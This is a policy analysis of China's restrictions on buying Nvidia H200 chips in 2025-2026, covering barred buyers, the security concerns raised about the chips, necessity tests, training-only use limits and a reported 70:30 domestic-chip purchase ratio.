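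For a company with a state minority shareholder, the size of the stake matters less than the control that comes with it. If a state fund holds 30% of a company and the founder holds 45%, the company is not state-owned in the usual sense. If the founder held 10% instead and thousands of small investors held the rest, the fund would be the largest shareholder, and with the right clauses in the company's articles it could count as being in control. Company records reported by Reuters in 2021 showed that a state-backed investor had taken 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary. ByteDance has since received about 10,000 H200s, so a small state shareholding evidently does not put a company on the barred list. No reported case shows how a stake of 20% or 30% would be treated.

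### Northwestern Polytechnical University's two cards

The university case rests on better evidence than most because the buyer, Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, published the procurement result. The result, dated 21 October 2026, was for two H200 cards for the university's management school. The supplier was Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology, a little-known local company. Baptista (2026) reported for Reuters, in *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, that the university does research related to military aircraft, missiles and satellites. It has been on the US trade blacklist since 2001, and American officials would normally refuse a licence for exports to it.

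Whether China's own rules exclude the university is much less clear. It is not part of the armed forces. Under Chinese law it is a public institution, a category separate from government agencies and enterprises. The industry ministry supervises it, and some of its research systems might well count as critical information infrastructure, since the 2021 definition includes the defence industry. Two cards in a management school probably would not count. The exception for university research reported in January might help the university, though Tom's Hardware's *Beijing reportedly limiting H200 purchases to those with ‘special circumstances’* said the exception was limited to research and development laboratories.

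Baptista describes the cards as bought, but EconoTimes' *Chinese University on U.S. Entity List Names Supplier* (2026) notes that the result confirms neither delivery nor where the cards came from. Chinese law requires procurement agencies to check that a supplier can fulfil an order before they announce a winner, so delivery is likely but not proven. There is no sign that anyone sought import approval, and the supplier may have had cards already in China.

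In January the university's cybersecurity school awarded two seven-month contracts, for 441,700 and 441,000 yuan, to rent servers with eight H200s each. The contracts covered fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model to a new task, and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. If each contract covered one server, the school was paying about 7,900 yuan per chip per month. The management school agreed to pay 437,350 yuan for each card, which would cover about four and a half years of rent on one chip, and buyers also have to pay for the rest of the server. A ban on buying would therefore have little effect on a school with a seven-month project.

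The cybersecurity school signed up for H200 computing in the same month that customs told agents the chip could not enter China, and before Nvidia had sold any there under the new American policy. The servers must therefore have been abroad or held chips that reached China by other routes. The records give little information about either possibility.

Northwestern Polytechnical was not unusual. Baptista reviewed 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026 and found that universities and research institutes, several with close links to defence work, were buying or renting restricted Nvidia chips from domestic suppliers. Beihang University, another of the seven universities known as the Seven Sons of National Defence, bought four older Nvidia A800s in April. Its cybersecurity school had tried to rent H200-level computing power around the time of Trump's announcement in December 2025, according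 to the Reuters review of tenders. The records involve small numbers of chips, but the institutions listed them openly on procurement websites, which suggests that they did not expect trouble from the Chinese authorities for using them.

### The case against American chips

Beijing has published no security assessment of the H200. Its reasons come from complaints about the H20, unnamed officials and state media. They are that the chip may contain hidden functions, that Americans handle it before export, and that Washington can cut off the supply.

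The worry about hidden functions covers back doors, which would let an outsider get past the normal security controls and perhaps copy data; kill switches, which would let someone disable the chip; and tracking functions, which would reveal its location. In July 2025 the cyberspace regulator asked Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had back doors, according to Zhang and Woo's *China Calls US a 'Surveillance Empire' on Chip-Shipment Tracking*, published the following month. The state news agency Xinhua, reacting to reports that the United States was tracking chip shipments, warned that customers would go elsewhere if they saw American chips as "Trojan horses for surveillance".

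The danger depends on how the function would work. A back door can steal data only if it has a path out of the building, and a careful operator can disconnect the machine from the internet or inspect what leaves it. A kill switch could be harder to stop, because it might act on a timer or arrive in an ordinary software update. Tracking may require only timing a chip's reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server in Hong Kong within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of it and cannot be in Beijing. This works only if the chip can reach the server and nobody can forge its reply.

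Nvidia denies all of it. In a post of 10 December 2025, quoted by Asia Times, the company stated that its graphics processors "do not have hardware tracking technology, kill switches and back doors". The same post announced software that customers can install on their servers to collect information about their chips and send measurements from each machine to a portal that Nvidia hosts. The service is optional, and a customer that never installs the program sends nothing, so Asia Times went too far in concluding that Nvidia and its clients would be able to locate all the company's new chips abroad. Still, the software shows that Nvidia can build remote monitoring for its chips, and a Chinese official might reasonably ask what would happen if Washington made it compulsory. Baptista reported that members of both parties in Congress have already called for chip-tracking requirements.

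Nobody has published technical evidence that the H20 or the H200 contains a hidden function. The regulator's demand for an explanation was not a finding, and Nvidia's denial is only the seller's assurance. Jin Mei, a writer based in Guangdong, argued in the Asia Times article that buyers needed verification. Full verification is very difficult, though. An H200 has about 80 billion transistors, and an inspector who finds no hidden function cannot be sure that none exists.

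The second security concern comes from the American terms, which require the chips to pass through the United States before export. Officials in Beijing were uneasy about tampering or hidden vulnerabilities added while the chips were there, according to Reuters' sources cited in TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled*. The concern is plausible because documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, described American agents intercepting network equipment bound for foreign customers and planting surveillance tools in it.

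Still, the detour adds less risk than it seems to, because an American company designs the chip and writes its software. With Nvidia's cooperation, a US agency would not need to touch the finished product to compromise it. The detour does add a chance to tamper without Nvidia's knowledge. Secretly altering hundreds of thousands of chips would be a huge undertaking, but altering one server meant for one ministry would be much easier, and US officials learn who the customers are through licensing.

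The third premise has the most evidence, because Washington had already cut off supplies in 2022 and again in 2025. Nvidia's unexplained halt in November 2026 showed that deliveries can also end while American licences remain in force. After a cut-off, the chips a company already has keep working, but the company cannot replace broken ones or expand, and it may lose software updates. The damage builds up over months and years, so a buyer with enough warning can prepare for it.

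### The 2026 supply-chain regulations

In spring 2026 the State Council gave the fear of dependence a legal framework by issuing the Regulations on the Security of Industrial and Supply Chains (Decree No. 834). White & Case's *China issues new supply chain security regulations* dates them to 31 March, when Premier Li Qiang signed the decree. The official announcement, Xinhua's *China issues regulations on industrial, supply chain security* (2026), appeared on 7 April and states that they took effect on promulgation, which the translated text also dates to 7 April. Steptoe's *Two Regulations, One Direction* describes a companion regulation on foreign laws that China considers to reach improperly beyond their own borders.

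None of the 18 articles in the supply chain security regulations mentions Nvidia or AI chips. *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security*, which includes law firm Zhong Lun's full translation, shows three ways they could still matter for the H200. Government departments must list critical sectors and monitor whether supplies to them are stable. Companies and research institutes must ensure that their core technologies, information systems and data are "safe and controllable". If a foreign country imposes discriminatory restrictions on China, the State Council may prohibit or restrict imports or charge special fees. Everyone in China must comply with these measures, and a company that does not can lose access to government contracts.

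The duty to keep technology "safe and controllable" applies to both private and state companies. ByteDance could argue that an H200 in a well-guarded network meets the standard, and an official could reply that no product from a supplier under American control ever will. The regulations do not settle which reading is correct, and Zhong Lun noted that the details of the critical-sector list were still missing.

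The regulations cannot explain the list of barred buyers, since Bloomberg reported it three months earlier. They may explain the reluctance that followed, if they prompted the search for foreign dependencies that one of Reuters' sources described in May. They also gave Beijing a legal basis for openly restricting H200 imports in response to American export controls, but so far it has used only unpublished conditions.

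China had already separately prohibited a range of foreign cybersecurity software in the week of the January customs instruction, according to MLex's *China tightens tech supply chains with Nvidia H200 curbs, software ban* (2026). The H200 was one item in a broader effort to remove foreign technology, so suspicion of this particular chip cannot fully explain the restrictions.

### Whom the security reasons would exclude

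The risk of data theft justifies keeping the H200 from anyone who handles secrets, including the military and some agencies. It doesn't justify barring a state-owned company such as a distillery. It also applies to private companies that hold government data or personal information on hundreds of millions of people. A ban based only on this risk would resemble the 2025 H20 guidance, which depended more on the type of work than on who owned the buyer.

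A kill switch matters most where a sudden failure would hurt the public, so it is a reason to ban the chip from power grids, payment systems and telephone networks. Tencent is a private company, but much of daily life in China depends on its services. If officials believed that the H200 had a working kill switch, they could let Tencent use it for experiments but not for anything its users rely on. A tracking function would mainly be a problem for military sites and buyers who had obtained their chips illegally, and would reveal very little about a commercial data centre at a known address.

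Beijing let ByteDance and Tencent import 10,000 H200s each, which suggests that officials see a risk they can manage rather than a defect they have found in the chip. If they feared that every H200 had been compromised, the chip would be unsafe for everyone and they should not have allowed those imports. Barring only the likely targets makes sense if the main fear is that agents in the United States will alter a few servers on their way to specific buyers.

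The risk of a cut-off is the weakest reason for singling out these four groups. Washington can stop sales to a private AI company as easily as to a state bank, and the AI company would suffer more because it constantly needs new chips to keep up with its competitors. The risk is a reason to limit the whole country's dependence on Nvidia, but it would justify barring every buyer only if Chinese chips could already replace Nvidia's.

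A selective ban can still make sense even though most of the dangers apply to every buyer, because some buyers benefit more from the H200 than others. Companies that train large models gain the most. Mao Yu, a columnist at the Shanghai newspaper IT Times quoted by Asia Times, wrote that government-backed cloud providers and users in certain sectors continued to favour Chinese chips. Barring them loses little and keeps part of the economy running on hardware outside US control.

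The list of barred buyers would also suit a government that cared only about its chipmakers. State bodies are the customers Beijing can most easily direct, and every order they cannot give to Nvidia may go to Huawei or Cambricon. In July The Straits Times attributed the slow approvals to both cybersecurity concerns and fear that a flood of American chips would hold back the domestic industry. The data centre rule fits the industrial motive well, because it excludes all foreign AI chips without any reported finding against a particular product. It also fits the fear that Washington will cut off supplies, since Washington can restrict AMD and Intel as well as Nvidia.

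An inspection could help distinguish some of these motives. If Nvidia gave a Chinese laboratory access to the H200's designs and software, and the laboratory found no back doors, officials worried mainly about that risk should become more willing to let state companies apply. Officials worried about supply or Huawei's sales would have no reason to change their minds.

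## Purchases only when necessary, and only for some uses

A private company outside the barred groups still had to convince officials that it needed the H200 and that a domestic chip would not meet that need. Regulators had already applied this test to buyers of the H20, a weaker chip. Wu and Olcott (2025) reported in *China tells Alibaba, ByteDance to justify purchases of Nvidia AI chips*, citing three people familiar with the matter, that in August 2025 the industry ministry and other regulators asked Alibaba, ByteDance and others why they were ordering the H20 instead of a Chinese alternative. Two of the three said that some companies planned to order less as a result. One data centre operator described buying the H20 as not banned but "a politically incorrect thing to do".

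The cyberspace regulator also asked companies to justify their H20 orders, but its concern was information security, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Questions Tencent, ByteDance on Buying NVIDIA H20* (2025). A company could answer the industry ministry by comparing chip performance, but that would not reassure a regulator that suspected a back door.

### How the test changed

When Trump cleared the H200 in December 2025, Chinese regulators again considered making buyers justify their purchases. Trivium China's *China thinks twice about allowing imports of advanced Nvidia chips* (2025) cites a Financial Times report, based on two sources, that buyers would probably have to apply for approval and explain why Chinese suppliers could not meet their needs. Officials had not made a final decision. On 10 December the NDRC and the industry ministry asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent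 to forecast their demand, according to Tom's Hardware's *China holds 'emergency meetings' to discuss Nvidia H200 purchases*. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's 'Recent' China H200 AI Chip Approval Brings More Constraints Than Opportunities* (2025) describes a stricter test, under which officials would approve a purchase only if the same work could not run on Chinese chips.

The mid-January instruction to buy only when necessary was harsher and less precise. The Information, citing two people with direct knowledge, reported that purchases would be allowed in special circumstances, such as for university research labs. Officials did not define "necessary", and Çelebi (2026) relayed in *Confusion mounts as China issues vague rules on Nvidia H200 imports* that the vagueness was deliberate.

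Approvals were not limited to universities. Two weeks later, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had them, but officials were still deciding on the conditions, according to Reuters' *China gives nod to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy Nvidia's H200*. One source told Reuters that the licences were too restrictive and that customers were not yet using them to place orders.

Feng reported that in July companies had to give the number of chips and their purpose, and also explain why they could not use a Chinese product. The Financial Times had described a similar requirement in December.

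### The university exception

Reporters have described the university exception in three ways. The Information wrote of university research and development labs. Reuters' *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say* summarizes that report as referring to research "conducted in partnerships at universities", which might let in a company with a university partner. Reuters' own source spoke of exemptions for "R&D purposes and universities". Under that wording, a company might not need a university partner. Since training a new model is research and development, the exception could then cover nearly every serious buyer.

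The narrowest version would take very few sales from Chinese chipmakers. If 200 labs each bought a server with eight H200s, they would buy 1,600 chips. But even this version can conflict with the ban on military buyers. The PLA Air Force Medical University in Xi'an sought eight H200s in August 2025, partly for medical AI research, according to the Reuters review republished by LexisNexis. It is both a university and part of the armed forces. The ban should presumably take precedence, because officials based it on security, but no report addresses the conflict.

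### Three meanings of "necessary"

Suppose a company asks for 10,000 H200s to train a model with 500 billion weights on 10 trillion fragments of text. At six operations per weight per fragment, training would take 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which 10,000 H200s running at 40% of their peak speed would finish in about 87 days. Huawei's Ascend 910C is rumoured to perform about 800 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, according to Wccftech, compared with roughly 1,000 trillion for the H200. If the Huawei chips ran at only 30% of their peak speed, the company would need about 16,700 of them to finish in the same time.

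If "necessary" means that no domestic chip can do the task, the request fails, because 16,700 Huawei chips could do it, at least in theory. Huawei has shown a system that links 8,192 chips, an approach that Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes as expensive but viable for training. Alibaba and Baidu had started to train models on chips of their own design by September 2025, according to *Alibaba, Baidu begin using their own chips for training AI models* (Sophia, 2025). Very few requests would pass this version of the test, since enough weaker chips can do almost any job.

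"Necessary" could also mean that no domestic chip can do the task at a bearable cost. At $27,000 each, 10,000 H200s cost $270 million. Buying 16,700 Huawei chips would cost no more than that only if each sold for about $16,200 or less, and the buyer would still have to pay for extra electricity and for engineers to adapt its software. Nobody has reported how large a premium officials consider bearable. A 50% premium might be painful for a start-up like DeepSeek but tolerable for ByteDance, so the richest companies would have the weakest case for buying H200s.

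If the test is whether domestic chips are available in time, the result depends on the market. Huawei shipped over 812,000 AI chips in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction as Nvidia struggles*, so 16,700 chips is about a week's supply. Huawei could probably fill one such order, but it has many large customers wanting chips at the same time. The company requesting H200s would have a good case during a shortage, but officials might refuse the same request a year later if Huawei had expanded production.

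| Request | No domestic chip can do it | None can do it at a bearable cost | None is available in time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 H200s to train a very large model | Refused | Depends on the premium officials accept | Approved during a shortage |
| 100 H200s to train a small model | Refused | Probably refused | Probably refused |
| 10,000 H200s to run a chatbot | Refused | Probably refused | Approved during a shortage |

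The July decisions fit the last meaning best. The Information reported that the approvals would offset a shortage caused by soaring demand. Alibaba was among the companies that could buy, even though it already trained some models on its own chips. This is hard to reconcile with the strictest meaning, unless officials judged each task separately.

The number of chips a company requests depends partly on its deadline. With 5,000 H200s, the same model would take 174 days to train, about three months longer than with the 10,000 requested. An official could agree that the work needs H200s and still decide that the company can wait. The official might also point out that the company could train abroad, as Alibaba and ByteDance have done in Southeast Asian data centres, according to eWeek's *ByteDance AI Chip Shift Tests US Export Controls in China* (2026). That argument became weaker in November,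 when the United States tightened its rules on such data centres.

Applying is also awkward because a company has to tell the government that Chinese chips are not good enough while the government is urging companies to buy them. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, notes that the big technology companies have been cautious about signalling that they need Nvidia chips. Applying is even more awkward for Alibaba and Baidu, because to make a convincing case they would have to explain why their own chips are inadequate.

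### Training only, on public data

Under the use limits reported in July, approved H200s were for training, while Chinese processors handled inference. The H200s could process only "public data, not sensitive data such as Chinese customer information", according to The Information, quoted in Trivium China's *Beijing rations Nvidia H200 chips to its top AI firms* (2026). These limits would prevent a company from buying H200s to run a chatbot, which a necessity test alone could allow during a shortage.

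TrendForce's *China Reportedly to Allow NVIDIA H200 Imports* (2026), which relies on another outlet's summary of The Information's reporting, gives a slightly different account. It describes the chips as "exclusively" for training but reports that officials told companies only to "prioritize" Chinese chips for inference. Both statements can be true if companies may still use foreign chips they already own, such as the H20, for inference, but not new H200s.

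It is not known whether these limits applied to the roughly 10,000 chips that ByteDance and Tencent each received by August. According to Moon, the Financial Times reported that Beijing was easing its restrictions to help companies train cutting-edge models, which is consistent with a training-only limit. In December, officials had considered a different limit, barring H200s from sensitive sectors such as finance and energy.

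The training-only limit reserves new inference work for Chinese chipmakers. The data limit is meant to reduce the harm from leaks. If an H200 has processed only public web pages, a back door in it would reveal little that outsiders cannot already read. The back door might still expose the model's weights, which are among a company's most valuable secrets, so the limit protects customers better than it protects the company.

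### Why inference is easier to move to Chinese chips

The weights of a finished model do not change, so a company can run copies independently on many small groups of chips. Training requires thousands of chips to work together. After each step, they combine their corrections to the weights, which total a terabyte for a model with 500 billion weights at two bytes each. Every chip has to wait for the slowest, and a single failure can stop the run until engineers restart it from the last saved copy. If each chip fails once every five years on average, a failure occurs about every seven and a half months in an eight-chip inference server, every 4.4 hours in a training cluster of 10,000 chips, and every 2.6 hours in one of 16,700 weaker chips.

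Software widens the gap. Developers write much of their AI code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and have to rewrite and tune it for CANN, Huawei's equivalent, to run it on Huawei's chips. For inference, engineers can do most of this work once for a finished model that then serves millions of users. Researchers change their training code constantly, so they have to keep adapting it. Small numerical errors also matter more in training because they can build up over many thousands of steps.

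The chips themselves are closer in memory bandwidth, which matters most for inference. Wccftech lists Huawei's Ascend 950DT at 4 terabytes a second, 83% of the H200's bandwidth, but its peak speed on 8-bit numbers is only about half the H200's.

TrendForce, citing Reuters, reported that ByteDance was in talks to buy inference chips from the Chinese company Iluvatar CoreX. Tom's Hardware reported that China had to withdraw demands that companies train on domestic chips. However, inference on Chinese chips is not necessarily cheap. According to Asia Society, linking thousands of weaker chips does much more to speed up training than to lower the cost of each word fragment a model produces.

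The training-only limit also stops companies from using H200s to serve customers (inference), where much of the shortage is. In April, Trivium China (2026) wrote that the industry had been warning for months that it did not have enough chips to serve its customers. Neil Shah, an analyst quoted in Counterpoint Research's *Chinese companies are ramping up homegrown AI chips* (2026), described a shift "from training to massive inference scaling". H200s could still help indirectly if companies used them for training and moved older chips from training to serving customers.

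### Hard cases

Reinforcement learning is the hardest case for the training-only limit. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and the computer adjusts the model's weights to make good attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is technically inference, although no customer sees the output. Generation takes about two operations per weight per token, compared with six for learning, but it runs less efficiently because the chips spend much of their time reading memory. If generation reaches 10% of peak speed and learning reaches 40%, and the model learns from everything it generates, generation takes 57% of the chips' time.

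If the limit depends on the purpose of the work, all of reinforcement learning counts as training. If it depends on the type of computation, the company would have to generate the model's attempts on Chinese chips and keep sending those chips the updated weights. Engineers can do this, but different chips round numbers slightly differently, which can make training unstable. Purpose is the more sensible criterion, because reinforcement learning is now a main part of training the cutting-edge models that Beijing reportedly wants to help.

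Fine-tuning a model on customer records is clearly training, but it uses forbidden data. Removing the customers' names would not make the records public. However, the company could train the model on public data with H200s and then fine-tune it on Chinese chips, because fine-tuning is a much smaller job. Fine-tuning the 500-billion-weight model on a billion fragments of customer records would take about 145 Ascend 910Cs one day.

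A lot of useful data is neither public nor sensitive, such as textbooks licensed from a publisher or a company's own source code. The reported wording does not make clear whether companies could train models on such data. It also refers specifically to Chinese customers, so officials would have to decide whether ByteDance could use data from TikTok users abroad.

It is also unclear what a company may do with its H200s between training runs. If 10,000 chips last five years, they lose about $148,000 in value a day, or about $2 million over two idle weeks. The company would be tempted to use them to serve customers, but a strict limit would forbid this even if its Chinese chips were overloaded. It could instead run smaller training experiments or test its new model, though testing involves having the model answer questions, which raises the same problem as reinforcement learning.

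### How officials could check

No report describes a system for checking how companies use the chips. TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules* says the NDRC reviews all server orders. These reviews control only which chips enter the country, and companies could use them differently once they arrive.

Electricity use and network traffic could help inspectors distinguish training from inference. A large training run keeps the whole cluster busy for weeks, and most of the data moves between the chips. Inference for customers rises and falls with the time of day, and the answers are sent outside the data center. Officials could require companies to keep H200 clusters disconnected from the servers that handle customers' requests, and then inspect the connections. This would still allow reinforcement learning, because the text generated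 during training would stay inside the cluster.

The data limit is harder to check. Once a computer has turned customer records into numbers, inspectors can't distinguish them from web pages by looking at electricity use or network traffic. They would have to examine the stored data or trust the company's logs.

Chinese officials' main leverage is probably their power to reject a company's next application, since a company that wants more H200s has a reason to follow the rules for the ones it has. That leverage weakened in November, when Nvidia stopped shipping the chips.

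### The benefits and costs of vagueness

The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026) argues that officials probably left "necessary" undefined so that they could loosen the restrictions if Chinese models fell behind. A precise test would also be easier to manipulate. If officials approved any job that could not run on Chinese chips, companies would have an incentive to write software that worked only on Nvidia's.

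This flexibility can delay companies and cost them money. The Decoder relayed a report that some Chinese server makers had already placed non-refundable orders by January. Nvidia denied taking payment for undelivered orders, but in April the state-run newspaper Global Times complained that Nvidia required upfront, non-refundable payments, according to Trivium China. If Global Times was right, a company that ordered 10,000 H200s could lose $270 million if an official decided the purchase wasn't necessary.

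Makers of H200 parts had been working around the clock to prepare for shipments as early as March, but paused production after the customs instruction, according to a Financial Times report relayed by LexisNexis. They stopped mainly because the chips could not enter China, but without a clear rule on purchases, they also had little basis for deciding when to restart.

Beijing could reduce the uncertainty by publishing a list of the evidence applicants must provide and setting a deadline for decisions, while still letting the NDRC judge each case. This might also help Chinese chipmakers. Uncertainty about the H200 brings them orders now, but it also makes it riskier to spend years developing a training chip, because officials could relax the test just as the new chip goes on sale.

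## The proposal to tie H200 purchases to domestic chips

The necessity test protects Chinese chipmakers only when officials reject an application. Officials also discussed a matching quota, which would require each buyer to purchase domestic chips in a set proportion to its H200s. Chinese chipmakers would then get orders even when H200s were allowed in. Reports of the idea began in December 2025, and on 29 January 2026 one news service reported that Beijing had already imposed a 70:30 quota. No later report confirms that a matching quota took effect.

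### How a matching quota differs from other measures

Under a matching quota, the number of H200s a company can buy depends on how many domestic chips it buys. Other measures would have different effects, which the table shows for a company that wants 10,000 H200s at $27,000 each, using illustrative rates and limits.

| Measure | Effect on the company |
| --- | --- |
| Tariff of 10% | It can buy all 10,000 if it pays the government $27 million |
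| Volume cap of 6,000 | It can buy 6,000, whatever else it buys |
| Matching quota of 70 H200s to 30 domestic chips | It can buy all 10,000 if it also buys about 4,300 domestic chips |
| Encouragement to buy domestic chips | It can buy all 10,000, but officials may resent it if it ignores them |

The American rule caps the volume of exports to China at 50% of US sales. A Chinese company cannot raise that cap through its own purchases.

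The Decoder's *China expected to approve Nvidia H200 imports this quarter after initial hesitation* (2026) cites a Reuters report that China requires companies building chip factories to prove that at least half of their equipment comes from Chinese suppliers. Companies meet this local-content rule by choosing Chinese machines in place of foreign ones. But a cloud company could meet a quota tying H200 purchases to domestic chips by adding Chinese chips, and still buy every H200 it wanted.

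The version that officials considered in December is harder to classify as a quota or a cap. Tom's Hardware, citing The Information, described a cap on each company's Nvidia purchases relative to its existing and planned purchases of domestic chips. This amounts to a matching quota, because a company could raise its cap by planning to buy more from Huawei. It would be lenient for companies that already owned many Chinese chips.

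Encouragement to buy domestic chips becomes a condition if officials would refuse an otherwise acceptable application because it included too few of them. If officials also set the minimum number, the condition is a quota.

### What reporters heard

Under the proposal, each H200 purchase would come with "a certain ratio of domestic chips", according to the Reuters text in LexisNexis' *Nvidia considers increasing H200 chip output due to robust China demand*. Two people told Reuters that the idea was proposed at the emergency meetings officials held with technology companies on 10 December. It was still under consideration at the end of the month, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia sounds out TSMC on new H200 chip order* (2025).

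On 7 January The Information reported that Beijing had asked companies to pause their orders while it settled the terms. Outlets relaying the report differed on how likely Beijing was to require purchases of domestic AI chips. According to RTÉ's *China asks some tech firms to halt Nvidia orders*, Beijing "is expected to mandate" them, while according to Reuters' *China asks tech firms to halt orders for Nvidia's H200 chips* (2026), it "may mandate" them. RTÉ's wording made a decision seem much closer, though both outlets were describing the same story. A week later The Information reported that officials had been exploring the idea through "specified ratios", which would have let in a limited number of H200s, but had since hardened their position.

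A softer version of the proposal appeared on 23 January. Advisor Perspectives' *China Tells Alibaba, Tech Firms to Ready Nvidia H200 Orders* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's text, reports that Beijing would "encourage" companies to order some Chinese chips too, as a condition of approval. Catenaa's *China Ask Firms Including Alibaba To Order Nvidia H200 Chips* (2026), a summary of the same report, adds that officials had set no exact number. If so, Beijing could have refused a company approval for ordering too few Chinese chips without telling it how many would be enough.

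MLex, a news service that covers regulation, made the firmest claim. On 29 January, it reported in *China greenlights initial Nvidia H200 orders under 70:30 purchase ratio* (2026) that the first approvals fell under "a mandate requiring a fixed 70:30 purchase ratio" between Nvidia's products and domestic chips. It named Alibaba and ByteDance among the buyers and put the total at several hundred thousand H200s.

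Reuters' sources gave a different account of the same approvals. On 28 January they said officials were still deciding on the conditions, and Reuters mentioned the ratio only as a proposal that authorities had previously discussed. On 30 January, in The Standard's *China conditionally approves DeepSeek to buy Nvidia's H200 chips*, Reuters' sources said the conditions for ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek were still not final, and one said the NDRC was deciding them. Jensen Huang told reporters in Taipei on 29 January that Nvidia had not been told of the approvals and that he believed China was still finalising the licence.

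MLex is the only outlet known to have reported the 70:30 ratio from its own sources, and the Reuters report a day later contradicts its claim that the condition was already settled. MLex may well have had good sources, though, since its total fits the 400,000 chips that Reuters reported. Officials may have told companies to expect that ratio while the NDRC was still working on the final terms. "Fixed" could then have meant that the ratio would be the same for every buyer, not that the decision was final.

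Evidence from later in the year gives the claim little support. *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, Wang and Delach's review of Chinese commentary for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites an article from March 2026 but still describes the quota as a possibility Beijing was exploring. Wang and Delach may have been relying on the January reports. MERICS's *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth* describes Beijing as steering companies and data centres towards Huawei and Cambricon, but does not mention a ratio.

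By July, the reported use limits reserved the H200 for training and left inference to Chinese chips, but did not fix a proportion between them, according to 권 (2026), in *중, 알리바바·딥시크에 엔비디아 H200 구매 허용 추진*, a Korean account of The Information's reporting. Neither The Straits Times nor Feng mentioned matching purchases when listing what buyers had to explain in their applications, and TechRepublic did not mention them when reporting the August deliveries. These omissions do not prove that Beijing dropped the quota, but it would have been odd for all of these reports to leave out a rule that obliged companies to spend billions of dollars on Chinese chips.

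Even if MLex was right, the quota probably did not apply to any deliveries in the first half of the year. The Information reported in July that Beijing had not yet given local companies permission to buy the chips.

### What 70:30 could mean

A 70:30 ratio is undefined until officials decide whether Nvidia or domestic chips get the 70, and whether to count chips, money or computing power. The 400,000 H200s that Reuters reported would cost $10.8 billion at $27,000 each. If the ratio counts money and Nvidia gets the 70, buyers would have to spend about $4.6 billion on domestic chips. If domestic chips get the 70, buyers would have to spend $25.2 billion on them, more than five times as much.

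A calculation based on computing power also depends on the chips' relative speed. Nori Chiou, an investment director at White Oak Capital Partners quoted by LexisNexis, estimated that the H200 has two to three times the computing performance of the most advanced domestic chip. If a domestic chip is half as fast as an H200, buyers need two to match the computing power of one H200.

| What officials count | Domestic purchases if Nvidia has the 70 | Domestic purchases if domestic chips have the 70 |
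| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of chips | About 171,000 chips | About 933,000 chips |
| Spending | About $4.6 billion | $25.2 billion |
| Computing power, H200 twice as fast | About 343,000 chips | About 1.87 million chips |
| Computing power, H200 three times as fast | About 514,000 chips | 2.8 million chips |

If a domestic chip costs $15,000, the lightest version of the proposal would cost buyers about $2.6 billion and the heaviest $42 billion, about 16 times as much.

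The 70 in the ratio is probably Nvidia's share. MLex names Nvidia's products first, and the reverse ratio would have required buyers to find 933,000 domestic chips on top of what they already needed. That would have been difficult, since Huawei shipped only about 812,000 AI chips in all of 2025. It is unclear from MLex's headline and summary whether "purchase ratio" refers to the number of chips or to money.

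A rule based on computing power would also need a standard measure. Chiou's estimate of a domestic chip's speed is much lower than the rumoured peak speed of Huawei's Ascend 910C, which is about 80% of the H200's on 16-bit numbers. The 910C figure would put the quota at about 214,000 domestic chips if Nvidia supplied 70% of the computing power. Measuring speed on 8-bit numbers would give another total, and every chipmaker would have a reason to lobby for the measure that most favoured its own chip.

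The number of H200s a company could buy also depends on when it buys its domestic chips. For example, a company might own 100,000 domestic chips and plan to buy 50,000 more. If both count, as in the December proposal, a 70:30 quota that allows 70 H200s for every 30 domestic chips would let it buy 350,000 H200s without adding to its planned domestic purchases. If only the planned chips count, it could buy about 117,000. If officials count only domestic chips ordered together with the H200s, neither the chips it owns nor those it plans to buy separately would count.

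### The quota as a hidden tax

Economists would treat a matching quota as a tax on the H200. On each domestic chip that a buyer would not otherwise have bought, the buyer loses the chip's full cost minus what the chip is worth to them. The tax on one H200 is that loss multiplied by the number of domestic chips required per H200.

Suppose a domestic chip costs $15,000 but is worth $9,000 to a company that would rather buy more H200s. The company loses $6,000 on each domestic chip. If 30% of the chips it buys must be domestic and the rest are H200s, it has to buy about 0.43 domestic chips for each H200. The loss on those chips amounts to a hidden tax of about $2,600 per H200, or 9.5% of the H200's price. If 70% must be domestic, it has to buy 2.33 domestic chips for each H200, and the tax rises to $14,000, or 52%.

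The quota would not affect a company that already planned to buy enough domestic chips to meet it. ByteDance planned to spend about 100 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2026 if China allowed H200 sales, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed by BNN Bloomberg. If the quota required 30% of chip spending to be domestic, ByteDance would need to spend about 43 billion yuan on domestic chips. If it had intended to spend 50 billion anyway, the quota would bring Chinese chipmakers no new orders from it.

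A company that wants 100,000 H200s and already plans to buy 30,000 domestic chips falls between these cases. Those chips cover its first 70,000 H200s. For the remaining 30,000, it must buy about 12,900 more domestic chips, at a total loss of $77 million. The tax averages less than $800 per H200 over the whole order, but each H200 beyond the first 70,000 costs about $2,600 extra. The company will consider the $2,600 when it decides whether to order more.

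Unlike a tariff, this tax brings the government no revenue. If Huawei spends $10,000 to make the $15,000 chip, it earns $5,000 on the sale while the buyer loses $6,000. The $1,000 difference is wasted, because the chip costs that much more to make than it is worth to the buyer. The buyer in effect pays for a subsidy that would otherwise have to come from the state budget.

A stricter quota can bring domestic chipmakers fewer orders. If an H200 is worth $35,000 to the company, it gains $8,000 by buying one at $27,000, so it will accept a tax of $2,600 and buy both kinds of chip. If the tax is $14,000, it will buy only the H200s that its planned domestic purchases already cover, and it will have no reason to add any domestic chips.

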